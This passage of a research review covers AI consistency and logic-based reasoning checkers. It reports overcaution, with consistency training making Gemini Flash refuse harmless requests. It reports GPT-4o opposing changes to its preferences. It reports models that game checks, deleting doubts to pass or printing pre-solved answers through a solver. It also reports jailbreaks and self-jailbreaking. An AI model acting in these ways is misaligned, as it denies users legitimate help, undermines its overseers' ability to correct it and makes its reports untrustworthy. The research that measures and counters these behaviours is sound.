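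Across these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs than in the shorter ones, although both were about as accurate. However, when developers' settings gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

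Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 8 to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 33%, although both kinds of error have fallen.

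The study also tested whether averaging several answers reduces error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change, so averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of the variance. If half of a model's error were variance, that would cut the total error by about 48%, and nearly all of the remaining error would be bias. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt and make another.

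They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would encourage anyone who hopes to make models safer by making them more consistent. But their tasks had clear targets, and they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing on those tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias will dominate as models improve. For example, a customer service model rewarded for closing complaints might become better at discouraging customers from complaining.

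Some evidence suggests that agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) can repeat the same mistakes from run to run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents that acted in much the same way on every run were more often right overall. On hard tasks, though, the scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong. The study defined hard tasks as those that the models mostly failed, so a high failure rate was expected, but consistent behaviour on these tasks did not indicate success.

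### When stability improves conduct

The best evidence that consistency can help comes from training models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this training to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to grant a harmful request by disguising it, for example as role-play.

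The more effective method against jailbreaks starts with a plain prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and records the model's answer. It then adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt. A second method trains the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts. Neither method requires people to write the target answers.

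With the first method, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. In one test, training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Flash also became overcautious. On a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this.

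The method works because the model already behaves well when the prompt is plain, and training extends that behaviour to disguised prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model "consistently *unsafe*". To prevent this, they kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request and granted the disguised one. Much of the safety came from this choice, because training on the reverse examples would have taught the model to grant both requests.

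Reasoning models also seem fairly good at keeping a correct answer when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this". They scored how consistently it kept the right answer, giving early failures more weight. Eight of the nine scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, though the differences were small to moderate. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges (94.9%) but averaged 86.3% during them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

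The study had only one older model for comparison, GPT-4o, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes since then. It also challenged only correct answers, so standing firm was always right. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, but it would also keep recommending ten times the usual dose after a nurse pointed out the error.

Both studies measure stability rather than logical consistency. They test whether a model's response stays the same under pressure or irrelevant changes, but not whether its statements could all be true together. For example, a model that refuses a request and later grants it has behaved unstably, but it has not necessarily said anything contradictory.

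Models that give stable factual answers may still not refuse harmful requests consistently. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that refused such requests at first became much more likely to comply as a hostile user persisted. Safety fell from nearly complete in the opening turns to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation.

### Coherent preferences that nobody would want

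A model's preferences can also be coherent or incoherent. If it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it should prefer *x* to *z*. If it prefers *z* to *x* instead, its preferences are circular. If a model can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are never circular, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They varied the order of the options and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form circles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns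 are circles.

The other six patterns are the six ways to rank three outcomes, and all six are equally coherent. Reversing a good ranking gives a terrible one with the same number of circular preferences. Greater coherence therefore doesn't show which outcomes a model ranks highest.

Some of the rankings were alarming. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve to the answers for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. On this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

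These were hypothetical choices in a format that asked for only "A" or "B", so they don't show that GPT-4o would act on such a ranking. The rankings did partly carry over to open-ended questions, where the largest models picked their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to rank outcomes lower if they would give an AI system coercive power, which is reassuring. But these models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed later. If coherent preferences are harder to correct, coherence could make bad preferences more dangerous.

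### Better reasoning without better conduct

Developers often train a model to reason after they have taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If good reasoning led to good conduct, the extra training should at least preserve those behaviors. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested this by comparing reasoning models with similar models that lacked the extra training. The reasoning models were trained through imitation of written reasoning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good results) or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. The table shows average results on ordinary prompts, and lower is better in every row.

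| Measure | No reasoning training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of responses | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Distillation improved some conduct, reducing leaks of private information from 96.5% to 49.7% in a test where the prompt encouraged disclosure. The study's summary comparison looks worse because it takes figures for different kinds of conduct from different training methods. In that comparison, accuracy on a set of maths problems rises from 49.8% to 70.8%, while a score for resisting harmful prompts, measured on distilled models, falls from 80% to 20%.

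Kini and colleagues suggest that the training changes a model's responses broadly, while nothing in it specifically protects good conduct. They found that models whose responses shifted most tended to show the sharpest declines, but don't claim to have proved the cause. They tested only fairly small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and measured reasoning by accuracy rather than logical consistency.

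Switching reasoning on and off within one model gives a cleaner comparison. In a test of models playing teachers, *EMNLP* (2025) reports that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-235B raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.68 to 0.89. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that recognised a request as harmful early in their chain of thought but then reasoned their way into complying. Both results weaken the assumption that a model which reasons more will behave better, though neither shows that consistency causes harm.

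Some researchers therefore assess reasoning and conduct separately. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines "reasoning safety" as reasoning that is logically consistent, efficient and resistant to manipulation. The paper calls this "orthogonal" to content safety, which concerns whether the output is harmful, because a logically sound chain of thought can still produce harmful content. This separation follows from the paper's definitions, so it isn't evidence of how often reasoning safety and content safety occur together in practice.

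Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise treat consistency and safety as separate dimensions of an agent's reliability, alongside robustness and predictability. They scored 15 models on twelve measures and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. Scoring the same agents on consistency and safety lets researchers check whether the two rise together, although even a strong correlation wouldn't show that one causes the other.

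### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have raised a model's *logical* consistency alone and then measured whether the model did less harm. *History Anchors* changed the demand for consistent behaviour, Irpan and colleagues changed stability, and the models Kini and colleagues compared differed in much more than their logic.

In the missing experiment, researchers would take several copies of one model and train half of them on groups of related factual questions, rewarding answers that were consistent with each other, whether or not they were correct. The other half would get the same questions and the same amount of training but random rewards, so that any effect of the extra training itself would appear in both groups.

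Before testing for harm, the researchers would have to confirm that consistency had risen on kinds of questions they had not used in training. This may be difficult, since the forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably on others. The researchers would also have to check that accuracy and the tendency to refuse had stayed the same. A model that declines to answer never contradicts itself, so rewarding consistency could produce a model that does less harm only because it refuses more often.

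The researchers would then give both groups the same opportunities to do harm, such as requests for dangerous help, office tasks with a dishonest shortcut, and dosing cases with a missing test result. Graders would score each response without knowing which group it came from. If the untreated models acted harmfully in 5% of cases, detecting a fall to 4% in the treated models with 80% probability would take about 6,700 independent cases per group. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because identical training runs can produce models that behave differently.

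They should repeat all of this with a model they have deliberately given a bad rule, such as recommending one company's drugs regardless of what the patient needs. If consistency merely extends the rule a model mostly follows, the training should reduce harm in the ordinary model and increase it in the one with the bad rule. If harm fell in both, the case that consistency itself improves conduct would be much stronger.

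## How a written argument is translated into logic and checked

A model's answers can agree with one another even if many steps in the argument behind them don't follow. To find those steps, a program has to translate each step into a formula, work out what it relies on, and test whether it follows. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues published in November 2025, does this for tax law and biomedicine as well as for logic puzzles. It also gives a reason whenever a step fails, which makes VeriCoT's own mistakes unusually easy to study.

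### Charlie's benefits

VeriCoT keeps a list of accepted statements, which starts out empty, and takes the steps of a chain of thought in order.

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver tests whether the accepted statements contradict the formula. If they do, the step is *contradictory*.
3. If they don't, the solver tests whether they entail it. If they do, VeriCoT adds the formula to the list and moves on.
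4. If the accepted statements leave the matter open, a language model writes premises that would support the step, taking them from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any premise that contradicts the list and repeats the entailment test with the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.
5. As an option, a language model judges the premises. It asks whether the source supports those that came from a text, and whether those that came from common sense are acceptable.

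A step that the translator can't express in the solver's language is *untranslatable*. The argument is valid only if every step passes.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

The model's first step repeats the facts about Charlie, which become this formula (∧ means "and"):

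birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

The list is empty, so nothing entails the formula yet. The language model finds the same facts in the question and supplies them as a premise, so the step passes.

The second step says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023:

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

At this point the translator has no term for age. VeriCoT first asks for a translation in the existing vocabulary. When that fails, it lets the language model declare a new term and try again, up to three times. The accepted statements include Charlie's birth year but nothing that connects birth years to ages, so the language model adds a premise from common sense (∀ means "for all"):

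∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

The third step is a rule, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies (∃ means "there is"):

∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)

The document's rule is the same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18". Everyone 18 or younger is under 21, so the document's rule entails the model's narrower one. The last step, Qualifies(charlie), follows from the list without any new premise.

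Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had said "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But the premise they give doesn't contradict it. The premise says that Charlie is at most 18, which is also true of a boy of 15. The right verdict would be "ungrounded". To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as:

∀x, y. age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1

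This makes Charlie at least 17. The argument fails whether the verdict is "contradictory" or "ungrounded", but a user may well read the first as "false" and the second as "possibly true". Here, the verdict depends on which half of a commonly known fact about ages the language model happened to write down.

VeriCoT can label a claim ungrounded even when the source text contradicts it, because the solver checks each step only against the premises VeriCoT has collected, not against the whole document. In one real example, a logic puzzle stated that the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. The model's argument included the claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of anything eating anything. The puzzle's text contradicts this, but VeriCoT labeled the claim ungrounded because the fact about the rabbit was not among the collected premises.

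### What a pass says about the answer

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. They measured the pass rate, the precision (the share of passed arguments that reached the right answer) and the accuracy on all questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three and does not appear in their paper.

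| Dataset | Pass rate | Right answers among passed arguments | Right answers overall | Right answers among failed arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | about 79% |

With *r* for the pass rate, *p* for precision and *a* for overall accuracy, the calculation is:

accuracy of failed arguments = (a − r × p) / (1 − r)

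For ProofWriter this gives (75.8 − 0.452 × 94.1) / 0.548, or about 61%.

On ProofWriter, arguments that passed were about 33 percentage points more likely to have the right answer than arguments that failed. The gap was only 4 points on BioASQ, with a margin of error of about 9 points for 340 questions, and 8 points on SARA, with a margin of about 10. Both of these smaller gaps could be due to chance.

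On ProofWriter, 56% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones passed the check. On BioASQ, 26% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones passed, so a biomedical answer that fails is only slightly more likely to be wrong than it was before the check.

The likely reason is that a ProofWriter puzzle contains everything needed to answer it. If an argument uses only the stated facts and rules, and each step follows, the answer must be right. A biomedical answer also depends on how one reads the abstracts and on background knowledge they leave out. A model can easily give the right answer with a sloppy argument, or build a tidy argument on a misreading.

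Feng and colleagues describe a pass as a strong predictor of a right answer, and precision exceeds overall accuracy on all three sets. But the SARA results are discouraging for someone who wants to act only on approved answers, because VeriCoT would approve about one tax answer in seven, and 13% of those would be wrong.

### Premises made to order

Almost all of the approvals depend on premises the language model writes. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from writing premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People and models both leave a great deal unstated when they argue, so a checker that could use only what earlier steps had stated would reject nearly everything.

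But a checker that may add premises can make almost any step valid. Let K be the list of accepted statements and F a new step that K doesn't contradict. Then K and F can be true together, so F passes the consistency test as a premise. With F as a premise, the step follows from itself:

K ∪ {F} ⊨ F

(The symbol ∪ adds F to the list.) Logic alone therefore rules out only steps that contradict the list. Any other step can pass if the language model writes the premise it needs. This was harmless in Charlie's first step because the premise, though identical to the step, came from the question. It is riskier when the premise comes from "common sense".

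In one of the tax examples, the question was whether a section of the tax code applied to Alice, who had paid Bob for agricultural labour. The only information supplied about the section was that it applies to agricultural labour. One step of the argument was that the section covers *all* agricultural labour. VeriCoT added the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labelled it common sense. This premise had the same formula as the step. The check therefore relied on the assumption that the section has no exceptions, which a tax adviser would be expected to verify.

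The judge in the fifth stage is meant to catch such premises. It rated 83.9% of the commonsense premises in tax law acceptable, compared with 93.0% in biomedicine and 90.5% on ProofWriter. If an argument needed three commonsense premises, each with an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time. These figures depend on the judge, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the premises.

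The other weakness Feng and colleagues admit is mistranslation. Even the formula for the benefits rule is slightly wrong, because it covers only 2023 and the rule in the document has no date. This makes no difference to Charlie's case, but a checker that reused the formula in 2024 would find no rule that applied.

Vocabulary is another source of error. Suppose a statute uses "dependant" in one paragraph and "qualifying child" in another. If the law defines them differently but the translator turns them into one term, an invalid argument can pass the check. A valid argument fails the check if the two mean the same but the translator creates separate terms, because no premise connects them.

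VeriCoT's reported precision doesn't measure how often translation errors occur, because it is based on final answers. An argument with a mistranslated step still counts as a success if its final answer is right. Measuring translation accuracy would require comparing the formulas with the original sentences, and the VeriCoT results include no such score.

### Rewriting an argument until it passes

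When an argument fails, VeriCoT can return the formulas, premises and errors to the model and prompt it to revise. In the base version, which doesn't show the model the judge's assessment of the premises, revision raised the pass rate on ProofWriter by 14.9 points, to 60.1%, and lowered precision by 4.0 points, to 90.1%.

Passed arguments with wrong answers rose from 2.7% of all questions before revision to 6.0% afterwards. Only failed arguments went back for revision, so the newly passed ones account for the whole increase. By calculation, about 78% of those had the right answer. That is above the 61% for failed arguments in general, but only slightly above the 75.8% that the model scored before any checking. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 74.1%.

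Revision did better on the other datasets. On BioASQ, the pass rate rose by 8.1 points and precision by 2.0. On SARA, the pass rate rose by 10.0 points, but precision fell by 1.5. Also showing the model the judge's verdicts didn't help much. On BioASQ, it produced more passes, but precision was 83.8% instead of 86.3%.

The published example of Alice and Bob gives some idea of what the model learns from the feedback. The original argument included the caveat that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because Alice was an American employer, and that the supplied text contained nothing about geographical limits. The translator couldn't express "might", so the step failed as untranslatable. The model deleted the caveat and the argument passed. The caveat may have been irrelevant to this question, but a checker that can't express doubt will reward a model for omitting doubts.

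In a biomedical example, the question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The right answer was yes. The first argument included the claims that these pores pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular weight) and that they pass large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons and reported a contradiction.

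The revised argument passed. Its premises, though, include all of the following:

- anything that passes through a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons;
- a channel called Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel;
- every macromolecule can pass through a Cx43 channel;
- every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.

The argument also includes the premise that a Cx43 channel exists. These statements can all be true only if no macromolecules exist. The solver still finds them consistent, because no formula in the new argument requires a macromolecule to exist. The first argument failed because it had such a formula. The revision left the conflict in place and only removed the sentence that exposed it. The consistency test worked as intended, but a biologist who read the four premises side by side would still have rejected them.

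### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT checks an argument only once it is complete. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogicTrack* that by then a user may already have acted on it, and an early error may have corrupted every later step. Their system checks each step as the model writes it. The model must separately state the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and the new conclusion. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, translates these into formulas, and the solver tests whether the conclusion follows.

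Each step then gets a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the question, any added common sense is acceptable and the premises don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or can't read the formulas. A step that the solver leaves undecided gets partial credit. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the step using the solver's feedback. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack accepts the higher-scoring one so that the argument can continue. LogicTrack therefore guides the model but can't guarantee that the final argument is valid.

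Hu and colleagues tested seven small models on eight sets of reasoning questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5% overall, and from 60.3% to 73.2% on SARA. The share of questions on which it gave the right answer and every step passed verification rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. On about 32% of all questions, it still reached the right answer through an argument with at least one unverified step.

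On LogiQA, a set of reading puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did much better on the logic check but answered fewer questions correctly. The share of its steps that failed the check fell from 46% to 16%, while its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%.

A comparison on SARA suggests that the solver isn't always what improves the answers. Hu and colleagues used each half of the score alone with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Scoring only fidelity to the facts of the case raised accuracy from 52.9% to 64.0%, though nearly half of the steps remained unverified. Scoring only logical verification cut the unverified steps to 8% but raised accuracy slightly less, to 62.5%.

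The verification figures also come from the same checker whose feedback guided the model's rewrites. GPT-4o-mini translated the steps and judged the premises, and for one of the checks it was instructed to be lenient and flag only direct, unambiguous conflicts. The main results don't include a separate measure of its translation accuracy. Part of the rise in verified steps may therefore come from the models learning to write sentences that GPT-4o-mini can translate, which is useful but not the same as reasoning better.

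### Training on the solver's verdicts

Checking every step is slow, so several groups have used solvers to train models that need less correction. In a simple version of this, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate arguments that had passed VeriCoT, and then to prefer passing arguments over failing ones. On ProofWriter, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 51.8% and the pass rate from 21.8% to 27.8%. Training on unchecked arguments left accuracy at 47.3%, so selecting arguments that passed seems to matter there. On BioASQ, training on checked arguments beat training on unchecked ones by only about a point.

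Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, use the solver more strictly. Their reinforcement learning method, Proof-R1, requires the model to write each step as a record of what it depends on, what it concludes and which rule of logic it applies. Suppose the premises are that managers and engineers have access to a building, and that Alex is an engineer and not a manager. If the model concluded that Alex has no access because he isn't a manager, the solver would find that this doesn't follow, and no later step could rely on it.

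A record scores 0 if the checker can't read it, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if its conclusion follows but it names the wrong rule or makes no progress, and 1 if it passes every test. Proof-R1 also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on. Only those steps share the credit for a right answer, but other valid steps can still receive their own score for validity.

Training raised the accuracy of GLM-Z1-9B, a small reasoning model, from 71.8% to 89.3% on a set of logic problems called ProverQA. The share of steps that followed logically rose from 82.6% to 95.0%, and the share that also applied the stated rule correctly rose from 52.5% to 87.3%. A model trained only on ProverQA also improved on ProofWriter, from 80.9% to 94.9% accuracy, so what it learned was not specific to ProverQA.

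Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without the step-by-step verification. This model answered 90.3% of the hard ProverQA problems correctly, compared with 92.6% for the full method, but only 57.7% of its steps passed the strict rule check, compared with 90.2%. A model can evidently get nearly as many answers right with far worse proofs. In another model, the training signals for valid steps and for right answers pulled the parameters in partly opposite directions, most strongly in the final layer.

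Proof-R1's problems supply their premises in formal logic as well as in English, so it doesn't test translation of the premises. That makes the solver's verdicts much more trustworthy than VeriCoT's, but the results don't carry over to documents written only in English, such as a hospital guideline or a tenancy agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

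In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the models that translate arguments into logic. Each model writes a complete program for the solver, runs it, and repairs it using the result or error message, repeating this until it is ready to answer. To show that a claim follows from the premises, the program must pass the usual entailment test and show that the premises don't contradict one another.

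The training examples come from a teacher model that attempts each problem several times without seeing the answer. Ganguly and colleagues keep an attempt as an example to imitate only if it reached the right answer and its program ran, reflected the problem and wasn't trivial. Attempts that reached the right answer with weak formal support serve as examples of what to avoid. This is sensible because a model that imitated them could learn to guess first and call the solver for show.

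They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. For the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, training raised accuracy per attempt from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. Its average number of solver calls per attempt fell from 4.1 to 2.5. The model had the same solver before training, so the gains come from using it better. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, already got 97.7% of problems right on all four attempts, and training raised this to 98.6%.

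Ganguly and colleagues state that a solver can return a correct verdict on a program that misstates the original problem. They therefore measure the quality of the programs as well as the answers, including a "grounding" score for how much of the problem the program represents. This score should catch an omitted premise, but it seems less suited to catching a reversed one, since "everyone with a permit may park here" and "everyone who may park here has a permit" mention the same things. Requiring a right answer during training catches some of these errors, but many of the benchmarks offer only a few options, so a bad translation will sometimes produce the right answer.

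### Translators that solve the problem first

All of these systems assume that the language model translates and the solver reasons. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, tested whether models follow this division of labour. They gave three open reasoning models puzzles about scheduling meetings, planning visits, filling in logic grids and stacking blocks. They told the models to write a program that would find the answer and not to work it out beforehand. They left out leading closed models because users can see at most a summary of those models' reasoning.

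In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model's chain of thought tried out possible answers anyway, and this took up 24% of all the reasoning text. In 77% of cases, the model had a complete answer before it wrote the program. A language model did the labelling and agreed with a human on 103 of 110 sample paragraphs.

Solving the problem in advance was usually only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer independently. But 9% of the 1,791 programs that ran had taken some or all of the answer from the chain of thought, and 47 simply printed it. Forty of those 47 came from one model writing Python programs for one kind of puzzle, and the models solved less in advance when they wrote for a solver. Outright copying may therefore be rare in systems like VeriCoT.

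When a program only prints an answer that the model reached in its chain of thought, the solver contributes nothing. In 19 cases the model's answer was wrong, and all 19 programs were wrong as well. When the model's answer was right, the printed answer passed every test, so checking outputs couldn't distinguish these programs from ones that used the solver.

Even programs that did their own search often repeated the model's mistake. Of the 84 that did so after the model had reached a wrong answer, only 32% found a right one, and 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. The model had probably misread the puzzle once and carried the misreading into both the chain of thought and the program. A solver's confirmation of a model's answer is therefore weaker evidence than a second opinion when the solver works from the model's own translation.

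Warnings in the prompt reduced the advance solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had more success when they replaced each name, time and duration with a placeholder such as "Person1" or "T1" and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the advance solving without reducing accuracy. They tested it with only two of the models, on the two kinds of scheduling puzzle, where the values are easy to separate from the structure.

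The same precaution would suit many of the decisions that people want to check with logic. In the dosing case, a translator could formalize the kidney rule before seeing any patient's kidney function, and in Charlie's case it could formalize the benefits rule without knowing when he was born. It then couldn't change the rule to fit an answer it had already reached. It could still write "below 50" instead of "below 30", and that error would affect every patient. Someone would therefore have to compare the formula with the guideline, or at least with translations from other models. But a hospital would need to do this only once for each rule, whereas VeriCoT writes new formulas and premises for every argument it checks.

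## Checking answers against a written policy, and what "99% soundness" means

Amazon sells a checker that translates a set of rules once and then tests every answer against that translation. The product, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering language models to other companies. It is meant for firms whose chatbots answer questions about written rules, such as an airline's refund terms or a bank's mortgage conditions. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the checker works and reports a soundness rate above 99%, meaning that the checker wrongly approved fewer than 1% of all the answers it tested. Of the answers it approved, fewer than 99% were right.

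### From a document to a verdict

A language model reads the policy document in pieces and turns each statement into variables and rules. A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, so that "fare" on one page and "ticket price" on another become one variable. The result is called a policy model, and one built from a 274-page document had 1,467 rules.

People can vet the policy model before any customer asks a question. A solver searches it for rules that contradict one another. Reviewers can read the rules as English sentences built from fixed templates, not written by a language model that might misstate them. They can also test the rules on examples. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy, where the software generates a scenario from the rules and the user marks whether it could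 really happen.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (what it says about the customer's case) and a conclusion (what is supposed to follow). The solver then counts how many of the translations support each claim of the form "if these premises, then this conclusion". With M for the policy model, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the main verdicts are, in the order in which the checker considers them:

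1. *Ambiguous*: too few translations support the claim. By default, all three must.
2. *Impossible*: M ⊨ ¬P. The premises contradict the policy.
3. *Invalid*: M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C. The conclusion must be false.
4. *Valid*: M ∧ P ⊨ C. The conclusion must be true.
5. *Satisfiable*: the policy and premises allow the conclusion but don't entail it.

Only "valid" counts as approval. The checker rules out "impossible" first because, as in the dosing case, contradictory premises would prove any conclusion.

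As with Hall and Eiers's sampled translations, agreement can't reveal a misreading that all three models share. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 translations, 260 of which produced the expected verdict but differed in meaning from a reference translation. A vote among five samples ranked a correct translation above a faulty one about 86% of the time. A model trained to spot such errors did so 96% of the time. The study didn't test Amazon's cross-check, although four of the researchers also worked on the Amazon paper.

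### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the checker with a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
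- A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." Here is the calculation with and without credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 on credits |
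| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can therefore get in with six cents to spare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled the chatbot's answer valid. They calculated the $35.75 correctly but ruled out the credits because using them reduces the discount. The solver didn't rule them out, and it found the combination that works.

The checker returned "satisfiable" because the visitor can get in with 15 credits but not with none. But the visitor asked whether they *can* get in, and they can, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The translation turned "can I visit?" into "is entry allowed?", whose answer depends on how many credits the visitor buys. The checker correctly withheld approval, but a customer service team might read "satisfiable" as "incomplete" rather than "false".

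The verdict also depends on what "the final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full $38.125 price instead, the total with credits is $35.94, the visitor can't get in either way, and the chatbot was right. Logic can't settle which reading is correct, so someone at the park has to decide.

### What the 99.4% counts

The main test used ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. An and colleagues ran each one three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had vetted the policy models by hand.

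| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

These four numbers give three quite different measures of quality:

- soundness rate = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- error among approvals = 10/(169 + 10) = 5.6%
- recall = 169/(169 + 962) = 14.9%

Recall, the share of valid answers that the checker approves, was about one in seven. About one in eighteen of the checker's approvals was wrong.

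The 5.6% is uncertain because it is based on only 179 approvals. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. This treats the 1,689 decisions as independent, but they are 563 cases, each checked three times. If the checker decided each case the same way all three times, the interval would widen to about 2% to 15%.

The soundness rate is easy to raise by approving less:

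soundness rate = 1 − (share of answers approved × error among approvals)

A checker that approves nothing scores 100%, because it makes no wrong approvals. One that approves 3% of answers at random would score about 99% on this test, because a third of the answers are invalid and it would therefore wrongly approve about 1% of all answers. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

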